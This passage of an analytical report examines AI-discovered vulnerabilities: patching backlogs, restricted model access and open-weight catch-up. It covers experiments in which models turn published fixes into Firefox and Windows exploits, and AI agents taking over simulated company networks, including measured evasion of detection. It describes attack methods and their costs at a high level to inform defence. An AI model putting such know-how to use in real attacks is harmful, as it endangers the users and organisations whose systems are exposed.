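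Maintainers also disagree with the model about which reports are urgent. About five months after the project began, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared their ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings High or Critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. If nine in ten reports are rated urgent, the rating doesn't help anyone decide which to fix first.

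Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes a similar case in OpenSSL, where the company AISLE had already found the flaw and supplied a fix. Users were safer in these cases, but the second finder's work was wasted. Garrity also questions the official totals. At the time, the dashboard counted 421 patches, but Anthropic's list of individual findings showed only 202.

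Findings also queue up when a company fixes its own systems. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to an emergency search of over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents then took over more of the work. They identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. They also had to work out which team owned each faulty system, and eventually did so acceptably in 90.6% of cases. To test the findings, they needed a working copy of each service. Follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had approved were not yet running on every machine.

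Release schedules add further delay. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes monthly, and Oracle has long published its fixes quarterly. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release and 45 for a quarterly one.

### Time to fix and share fixed

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports from researchers, passes them to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to produce a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its published cases, none of which credits an AI system. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so the flood of AI findings has not noticeably delayed these other reports. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

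Medians so close to the deadline suggest that vendors often plan around it and that many could work faster. Chrome's developers do work faster, taking a median of 50 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days.

However, these medians cover only flaws that somebody fixed. If a vendor fixes 100 reports in 100 days each and leaves 900 others untouched, its median is still 100 days. The share of reports fixed reveals such a backlog, and Lbath and colleagues collected it for nine sets of reports:

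| How the reports reach developers | Source | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own testing | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports to outsiders | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outsiders | Syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, reviewed first | 1,871 | 25% |
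| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Developers fixed 58% to 94% of selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programmes also differ in which software they search, how severe the flaws are and how many of the reports are correct, so the figures don't show that sending fewer reports would by itself raise the share to 90%. Project Zero picks important targets at large vendors with security teams, while many of Anthropic's reports went to volunteers.

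Developers also had less time to fix some of Anthropic's reports, which were only days old, while Project Zero's newest reports in this count were at least a month old. But recent reports can't explain all of the gap. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those 1,596 reports after more than five months. The true share could be higher if maintainers fixed some of them without telling anyone.

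Careful review doesn't prevent a backlog either. In Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme with Trail of Bits, security engineers check every finding, agree on the work with the maintainers and help to write patches. By November, maintainers had fixed only 24% of the reported flaws. Syzbot's share of fixes was similarly low before AI agents, so the problem isn't new, but AI has added many more reports.

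### Patches written by machines

If writing the patch is the slow step, AI could help with that too. A correct patch has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. Suppose two commands in a program share code that copies a name into memory without checking that it fits. A patch that checks the name's length in only one command stops the original proof of concept and passes the program's tests, but an attacker can still use the other command. The attacker may even learn where to look from the published patch.

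By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender, Google's patching agent. CodeMender tests whether each patch fixes the root cause without side effects, and submits only those that pass. The count includes only successful patches, so it doesn't measure CodeMender's error rate.

OpenAI built its Defense Factory after the emergency search. The system's rollback rate of 0.53% can leave out incomplete fixes. The conditions were also favourable, because OpenAI owns the code, can run copies of its services and has people review consequential changes. Only 0.81% of the findings that passed testing in those copies turned out to be false.

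A study from the password company 1Password, cited by Lbath and colleagues, was less favourable. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe many AI-written security patches as "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". The study's original title in August covered patches by leading models in general, but the version revised in November limits the claim to complex, novel vulnerabilities. The narrower claim is compatible with OpenAI's low rollback rate if most of OpenAI's fixes were routine.

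Benchmark results fall between the two. On a set of publicly known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 81% to 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, repaired 80%. In a separate test, a model's judgments of patches matched a careful human reader's 85% of the time.

Even an imperfect judge can help considerably. If an agent writes 1,000 patches and 800 are right, a judge that is correct 85% of the time on both good and bad patches accepts 680 good ones and 30 bad ones. The share of bad patches falls from 20% to about 4%, but the judge also rejects 120 good ones. The gain is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the patches, which is likely if both use the same model.

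Maintainers seem willing to accept patches that somebody has checked. They merged 69% of those Patch the Planet submitted and every Linux kernel fix that another agent, PortGPT, adapted for older versions. Adapting an existing fix is easier than writing a new one because a person has already decided what the repair should do.

### Finding or fixing?

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking, patching and releasing. OpenAI agrees, and says that patching is now what holds defenders back. In a simplified form of Pesoli and colleagues' cost model, the cost of one accepted fix is

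(G + V + R + T) / n

where G is the cost of generating candidates, V of checking them, R of preparing patches and tests, T of the maintainers' own review and release work, and n is the number of real flaws.

In a hypothetical example, a search costs $50,000 in model charges and produces 100 candidates, 90 of them real. Checking each candidate takes two hours. Each real flaw needs four hours of patch preparation and six hours of the maintainers' time. Labour costs $100 an hour. The total is $160,000, or about $1,780 per fix. If the model were free, each fix would still cost about $1,220. Halving the ten hours of patching and review would save almost as much as making the model free.

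The formula doesn't account for the many open-source projects where money can't buy more of the maintainers' time, at least not quickly, because only a few volunteers know the code well enough to approve a change. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy therefore promises to pace reports to suit maintainers.

The evidence from large vendors is mixed. Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing group took longer to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this result covers only flaws that were fixed and published. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 High or Critical flaws within about a month, while the 13 organisations Mosk studied made only about 470 additional disclosures a month. The two counts cover different software, and flaws in a company's private services never receive a CVE record, but the gap is large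 enough to suggest that many of the flaws found were still waiting to be fixed or published.

Fixing vulnerabilities is now clearly the bottleneck for the open-source projects that AI companies search, and probably for the largest vendors. In software that nobody has searched with a strong model, the bottleneck is still finding them. This includes many less popular products that attackers now have the resources to examine.

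Czarniak recommends that companies that can't check everything reserve intensive AI searches for important components where a crash can confirm the result, such as old C and C++ code. This keeps false alarms low, but it leaves out missing permission checks and other logic flaws, which attackers can still look for and which Czarniak says are the most common kind of flaw in business software.

### The head start from restricted access

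Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. How long this head start lasts depends largely on how soon an open-weight model catches up, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that on the institute's own tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,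 also rated the model level with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Lbath and colleagues estimate a delay of about eight months across twelve benchmarks, with a range of five to ten months.

AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had practised in controlled environments as part of training specifically aimed at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic compared its ability to exploit known browser-engine flaws with that of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%.

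If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 7 in Mythos Preview's. The two models are therefore indistinguishable on this test, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's 14% success rate is well below its rate in similar tests, presumably because the conditions were stricter, so only the comparison between the two models is informative. That comparison covers one narrow skill, and the best closed models had improved by then.

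#### How much searching the head start allows

A flaw that defenders find on the last day of a head start is still open when attackers catch up. The time in which searching does any good is therefore roughly

head start − time to fix

With a head start of four months (about 120 days) and a typical fix time of 108 days, only flaws that defenders find in the first 12 days get fixed in time. An eight-month head start gives defenders about 135 days to find flaws. If Chrome's developers fix AI-reported flaws in about 21 days, a four-month head start gives them 99 days. Fixing flaws a day faster helps as much as restricting the model for another day, and it also helps with every later model. These periods are shorter in practice because users still have to install the fix.

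For much open-source software, defenders' head start ended before the fixes arrived. Anthropic's dashboard showed only 421 patches about five months after Project Glasswing began, and GLM-5.3 was already available by then.

#### The argument over restriction

The argument for restricting access to a model is that it gives defenders some time, while releasing the weights is irreversible. AISI notes that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Z.ai also acknowledged the risk, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that its safeguards include screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but that critics object that these become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

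Once an open-weight model catches up with closed ones, attackers may also be able to run far more attempts for the same money. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Z.ai opposes restricting access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need strong defensive tools and shouldn't depend on a few companies for them. Restricted access did favour the largest vendors, and excluded all Chinese and Russian firms as well as independent researchers. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect of access controls on misuse, and conclude that restriction delays the spread of these skills by only a few months.

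Both arguments can be right. The delay is real but short, and its value depends on how many flaws people fix during it. Restriction made the most sense for Chrome and other products whose owners can search the code, write a patch and release it within weeks. It helped much less for projects whose maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

### New rules for disclosure

The growing number of reports has led recipients to demand better evidence. Google's reward programme for open-source software and GitHub's programme now require proof with each report, although nobody has measured whether this helps. The reference list of *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) includes two similar changes: a Bugcrowd policy against careless AI-written reports and a HackerOne requirement based on a researcher's record.

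Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maintainer keep a flaw private until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. This assumes that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Before 2026, researchers estimated that roughly 6% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. At those rates, someone else would find about 2% to 6% of flaws during a typical 108-day wait.

In their guidance, the Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as already public, since anyone else with a similar model could find it too. Developers can then discuss and repair the flaw in the open, which is usually faster, but attackers can read the discussion.

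Whether it is better to fix a flaw openly or privately depends on how likely attackers are to find it on their own. Suppose a private fix takes 90 days and an open one takes ten. An open fix gives attackers ten days to exploit the flaw, while a private fix gives them anywhere from none, if they never find it, to 90, if they find it at once. If attackers have the same chance of finding the flaw each day until they do, both fixes give them the same expected number of days when the chance of discovery within the 90 days is about 21%. Above that, the open fix is safer.

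A 21% chance within 90 days is far higher than the older estimates for an average flaw. It is plausible for a flaw that a widely available model finds easily, given that people were already discussing a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in October. But many of those rediscoveries were by other defenders, who do no harm. The kernel's rule makes most sense for flaws that people repeatedly find by running popular models on the same code, and less sense for a flaw that a restricted model needed thousands of attempts to find.

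## How long do machines stay exploitable after a fix is published?

Vendors take a median of about 100 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and the fix then protects only the machines that install it. Attackers can also use the fix to find the flaw, so every machine that has not yet installed the fix becomes easier to attack.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a large program may have to search millions of lines of code. Once the maintainers publish a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and examine only the parts that changed. Suppose the old version copies a username into a 64-byte space in memory, and the new version first rejects names longer than 64 bytes. An attacker learns from this change which function was faulty, which input reaches it and what kind of mistake it was. The attacker still has to trigger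 the flaw and get past the mitigations.

In open-source projects, the fix is often visible before users can install it, because the developers work in a public repository. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it ships the version that contains them. For the 18 Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues used in their tests, the median gap was 19 days. During that time, even a fully updated browser has the flaw.

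For closed-source software, attackers compare the binaries from before and after the fix. Specialised tools turn the machine instructions back into rough source code and match up the functions in the two versions. Microsoft also publishes a short advisory for each flaw with its monthly fixes, giving the flaw's type and severity.

Writing an exploit for a publicly known flaw (an n-day) used to be slow, and few people could do it, which gave defenders time to install updates. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear.

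### Exploits built from fixes

In their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues gave each model the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the JavaScript engine, one with the flaw and one without. They removed the maintainers' regression test, a small program that checks whether a flaw stays fixed and can show an attacker how to trigger it. The models had no internet access.

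Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 within 40 minutes. It finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. These times are based on the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and apply only if an attacker works on all the flaws at once. With Anthropic's safeguards turned off, Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced 11 proofs of concept but only two exploits.

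Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts on each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven of them, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. They received the old and new binaries, a partial reconstruction of the source, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. Together, the 18 cost about $2,200, little more than each of its eight exploits.

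Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". An administrator who postpones fixes because of these ratings may therefore be relying on an estimate of what human experts would bother to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws, and the Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. The model also received fixes already identified as security fixes, which an attacker watching Firefox's repository would have to pick out from the other changes.

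#### Six Firefox releases

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that included identifying the security fixes. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, only the information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

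KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had a copy of the browser and a few simple tools. It was told in one instruction to look for fixes that were not yet in the current release, and it then worked without help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements without mentioning the flaw, but the model recognised which changes mattered for security and chose which flaws to combine.

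The attack succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the surroundings. An attacker could skip some of that preparation, but the $1,000 covers only repeating an attack method that already works.

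The six successes were not independent. In the attacks on the most recent versions, the model combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one, so these were partly zero-day attacks. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it, and an attacker who wanted to continue would then have had to find a replacement. Faster releases alone would not have removed the unpublished flaw, although the chain still depended on the published fix for one of its parts.

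Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 using GLM-5.3 against Chrome, but the model failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

The two experiments show that capable models can turn some fixes into exploits within hours or days. Neither tested whether an outsider could break into a server over the network. The Firefox attacks require someone to open a web page. The Windows exploits ran on a server version of Windows, but they started with access to an ordinary account on the machine.

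### How quickly machines install fixes

In 2015 Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured how quickly 8.4 million vulnerable machines received fixes. According to Lbath and colleagues' summary of the study, fixes reached half of the machines in 27 days when programs updated silently and in 41 days when people had to update them. The figures are old, and automation may not account for all of the 14-day difference, because the programs and their users may have differed in other ways.

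The simplest model assumes that each unpatched machine has the same chance of installing the fix on any given day. If N machines have the flaw when the fix comes out, and half of them install it in H days, the number still vulnerable after t days is

N × 2^(−t/H)

For 100,000 machines, this gives:

| Days after release | Still vulnerable, half-life 27 days | Still vulnerable, half-life 41 days |
|---|---|---|
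| 5 | 88,000 | 92,000 |
| 30 | 46,000 | 60,000 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In this model, a machine stays vulnerable for an average of H / ln 2 days, where H is the half-life. That is 39 days with the shorter half-life and 59 with the longer one. For Firefox and other open-source programs, the total also includes the time between the fix appearing in the public code and its release.

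Silent updates greatly reduce the number of vulnerable machines after three months but hardly reduce it in the first five days, and those early days matter more as exploits arrive sooner. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft published its fix. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every 27 days, about 22,000 out of 100,000 would still be vulnerable by then. If an exploit were ready after 12 hours, about 99,000 would be. To get that down to 22,000, defenders would have to halve the number of vulnerable machines about every five and a half hours.

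Some current systems patch much faster than the 2015 averages. Xiao and colleagues' example of relatively quick patching is Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service for organisations. It typically offers an update to 90% of a fleet's machines within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the machines received the update.

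Other organisations are much slower. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study of enterprises by Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, which found that a patch for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. In the simple model, that implies a half-life of more than 54 days.

#### Devices that never get the fix

The model also assumes that every machine eventually gets the fix, but some never do. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting a device, or may be the only one who can change its software. Industrial controllers and medical devices often have to keep running, so their owners can install updates only during occasional maintenance periods.

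Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 machines never get updates and the rest have a half-life of 27 days. After 90 days, about 14,000 machines are still vulnerable, compared with 10,000 if all of them had that half-life. After a year, about 5,000 are still vulnerable, compared with fewer than ten. An old flaw can therefore remain useful to attackers for as long as people keep using machines that never get updates, and cheaper exploits make those machines more attractive targets.

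Programs that include other people's libraries can also stay exploitable after a library is fixed, because each program's own developers have to adopt the new version. In a 2021 study by Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, projects accepted 65% of the security updates that an automated service proposed for their components. Lbath and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding that most projects kept outdated components.

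#### One missed machine

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Lbath and colleagues cite, found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, even though these should be the first flaws they fix.

An organisation has not fully remediated a flaw if even one machine still has it, so this does not mean that 74% of the affected machines were unpatched. Suppose an organisation has 100 affected machines and patches half of the remaining ones every 27 days. After 90 days it has patched about 90 of them, but the chance that it has patched all 100 is close to zero. That chance would take more than six months to reach one half.

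Full remediation is still the more relevant measure for a company trying to keep out a determined attacker, who may need only one exposed machine to get in. The average share of machines patched matters more to a criminal trying to break into as many as possible. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same organisation.

### Are attacks starting sooner?

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Lbath and colleagues give Mandiant's figure for 2023 as 5 days. In their own measurement, based on CISA's KEV catalogue, the median delay between a flaw's CVE record and its entry in the catalogue hardly changed, staying between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

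These results don't conflict, because they measure different things. Mandiant averages the time from a patch to the first observed attack, counting it as negative if the attack came first.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can fall because attackers use more zero-days, even if they get no faster at exploiting flaws after a patch is published. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five of them as zero-days 19 days before the patch and the other five 21 days after it. The mean is +1 day. If seven of the ten were zero-days, with the same timings, the mean would be −7 days, a fall of eight days.

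This mix of flaws is realistic. Mandiant's analysts counted 97 zero-days among 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, or 70%, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. In 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. One such attack among 100 flaws would lower the mean by about three days.

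The KEV delay runs from the publication of the CVE record, rather than the patch, to the day CISA lists the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. For example, attackers might start using a flaw a week before the vendor publishes the patch and CVE record on the same day, and CISA might list the flaw three days after that. Mandiant's figure would then be −7 days, and the KEV delay would be +3 days.

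Lbath and colleagues also included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, which excludes flaws that attackers started using much later. Each year, between 24% and 30% of the entries appeared in CISA's catalogue on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend over time. That share indicates zero-day attacks better than the median does, but it misses zero-day attacks that CISA learned about only after that day.

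#### Attacks on published fixes

To find out whether fixes help attackers sooner than before, we have to exclude zero-days, which leaves 41 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the fix, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which comes to 5, 12 and 23 flaws. In earlier years, at least a quarter of such flaws went more than six months without a known attack, but in 2023 only two of the 41 did.

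Attacks on flaws with published fixes sped up before language models could find or exploit flaws in real software without much help. Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean also came before then. Even the latest figure covers 2025, the year before Mythos Preview.

There is little sign of a further acceleration in 2026. The median time from CVE record to public exploit code has risen to five days, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. However, the release of public exploit code is a poor guide to when attacks start. Mandiant found no consistent relationship between an exploit's release and its use, and attackers who write their own exploits have no reason to publish them.

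The KEV data for 2026 end in mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so they can't show whether attackers have used it to exploit the patch gap. They cover about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only selected partners had access to that model. We would therefore expect an unchanged delay even if open-weight models later make a large difference.

Neither measurement includes attacks that nobody noticed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* notes that spies increasingly target routers and other network devices, which usually lack the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers. The first attack on such a device may therefore have come months before the first one observed.

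The measurements also count flaws instead of victims. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and at least three more afterwards. Mandiant counts only the first attack in its mean, so it classes the flaw as a zero-day, even though some groups attacked organisations that could have installed a fix. If AI let hundreds of new attackers exploit such a flaw the day after its patch, neither measurement would change.

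The evidence suggests that attackers rely more on zero-days than they used to and, separately, that until 2023 they got faster at exploiting vulnerabilities after a fix was published. Whether AI has made them faster since then is unknown, but the experiments show that it could.

### Shortening the gap

Defenders can hide a fix for longer, release it sooner or get machines to install it faster. Each has a drawback, mainly because fixes sometimes break things.

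#### Hiding the fix

Mozilla's neutral descriptions of security fixes used to offer some protection, because few people would read every change to Firefox to find one. A model can read all the changes at little expense, and GLM-5.3 did not need the fixes to be labeled as security fixes.

Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship. This would have removed the half of their attacks on fully updated browsers that relied on published fixes. Attackers could still compare the old and new versions after the release, but by then users could install the fix.

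However, fewer people would review and test the fix beforehand. Volunteers who run early builds of Firefox often find faults before most users get a new version. Attackers can get the fix from those builds if it is included, but leaving it out makes mistakes more likely to reach everyone.

Publishing many fixes together makes it harder for an attacker to tell which ones matter, but it can also reveal several flaws that work in combination. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the fixes for such flaws at different times. This conflicts with the usual practice of collecting fixes into one large update, which saves users from repeated restarts.

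#### Releasing more often

Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, which shortens the average wait for a release from about 15 days on a monthly schedule to three and a half. But if a fix is public while it waits, an attacker can still use it to build an exploit before the release. On a weekly schedule, about 71% of fixes wait long enough for an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit, and about 93% wait long enough for one who needs 12 hours. Daily releases would ship every fix before the 48-hour exploit was ready, but half of the fixes would still be exposed to the 12-hour one. These shares assume that a fix needs no further testing after it becomes public, so the real ones are probably higher.

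Faster releases are still worthwhile because they shorten the time in which an exploit works. Against people who update at once, an exploit that takes two days to build is useful for at most five days of a weekly release cycle, compared with four weeks of a monthly one. The attacker also has to repeat the work for each release. At $1,000 a version, weekly releases would cost the attacker $52,000 a year, if a suitable chain of flaws were always available. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much faster releases reduce attacks in practice.

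#### Installing automatically

Automatic updates are better supported by evidence, but it still took 27 days to patch half of the machines in the 2015 study. One reason for such delays is that a downloaded fix often doesn't take effect until a restart. Firefox, for example, downloads updates in the background but keeps running the old version until the user restarts it. Microsoft can apply some Windows fixes without a restart, which removes this delay on machines that support it.

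The main argument against installing every fix immediately is the risk of an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand. The update was not a fix for a vulnerability, but a bad fix that reached every machine at once could do similar damage.

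Vendors limit this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first and stopping if those crash, but the delay gives attackers more time. Automated tests before installation take less time. In the 2021 study of component updates, 3% broke the build, meaning that the program no longer compiled or passed its checks. Developers can catch such failures before they affect users.

A company deciding whether to delay an update must weigh the risk that the update causes an outage against the risk of a break-in while it waits. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and waiting a week would reveal the problem. Waiting then saves $5,000 on average in outage costs. If a break-in would cost $5 million, the company should install the update at once when waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.1 percentage points. Cheap exploits raise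 that chance, so more updates will be worth installing immediately. Waiting also works only if others install the update first and discover its faults, so not everyone can wait.

Companies can reduce the risk by installing fixes immediately only where they matter most. Czarniak suggests a score from 0 to 100 that combines the severity of the flaw, the exposure and importance of the machine, and the likelihood of attack. In the example weighting, severity counts for 20% and the other two for 40% each. A moderately severe flaw (65) on an internet-facing server with customer data (100), for which a proof of concept exists (75), scores 83. An extremely severe flaw (98) on an internal machine without sensitive data (25), for which attacks are only theoretical (25), scores about 40.

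Czarniak also gives any kind of flaw that AI agents can easily exploit 75 points for likelihood of attack. As models improve, more flaws will qualify, so this part of the score will distinguish less between them and a machine's exposure will matter more to the ranking.

A published fix doesn't help devices that can't receive updates. Government guidance advises isolating them from the rest of the network, though Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well that works. An attacker may still be able to exploit an isolated device after breaking into a machine that is allowed to communicate with it.

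## What have automated attacks achieved against real and simulated networks?

A single exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine. To steal a company's data or shut the company down, the attacker then has to find out what else is on the network, obtain passwords or further exploits, and move from machine to machine. AI agents can now do all of this without help on simulated company networks. Criminals and spies have also let agents run large parts of real attacks. However, the public record of attacks has grown much less than the test results would suggest.

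### Simulated company networks

Researchers measure how well AI models attack networks on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that an attacker can break into without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

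In a 32-step attack, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can cause a large jump in how often it finishes. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%, though real steps differ in difficulty. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, which is too small a sample to show that the true rate doubled.

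AISI also has a range with industrial control equipment, Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. AISI had built a weak path into it for models to find, and Mythos Preview began with access to the network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

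Zero Energy, which AISI finished later in the year, was meant to be much harder. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and nobody deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still took over the network in every run they completed.

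| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

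All 23 successes came from one network, so they are good evidence that the models can reliably break into Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about other networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. This may have let them skip some of the protections, so it is hard to say how much of the hardening they overcame. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against the same kind of target, so the improvement between models is probably real even if the network was easier than planned.

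AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, which did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. Both results can be right, because Irregular's hardest challenges each required breaking a particular product, while an attacker on a company network needs only one path through its many machines, accounts and settings.

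At these prices, the cost of running the model would deter few attackers. An attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. If 1% of the attempts worked, each successful break-in would cost $16,800, which is little compared with what criminals can demand from a large company. A real attacker would also have other costs and would have to contend with defenders.

### Detection and refusals

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had active defenders, and The Last Ones did not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with monitoring and a real-time response to intruders.

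Irregular tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection, as a separate skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. On Irregular's shorter challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the average success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. At least on these challenges, the newer model was better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection.

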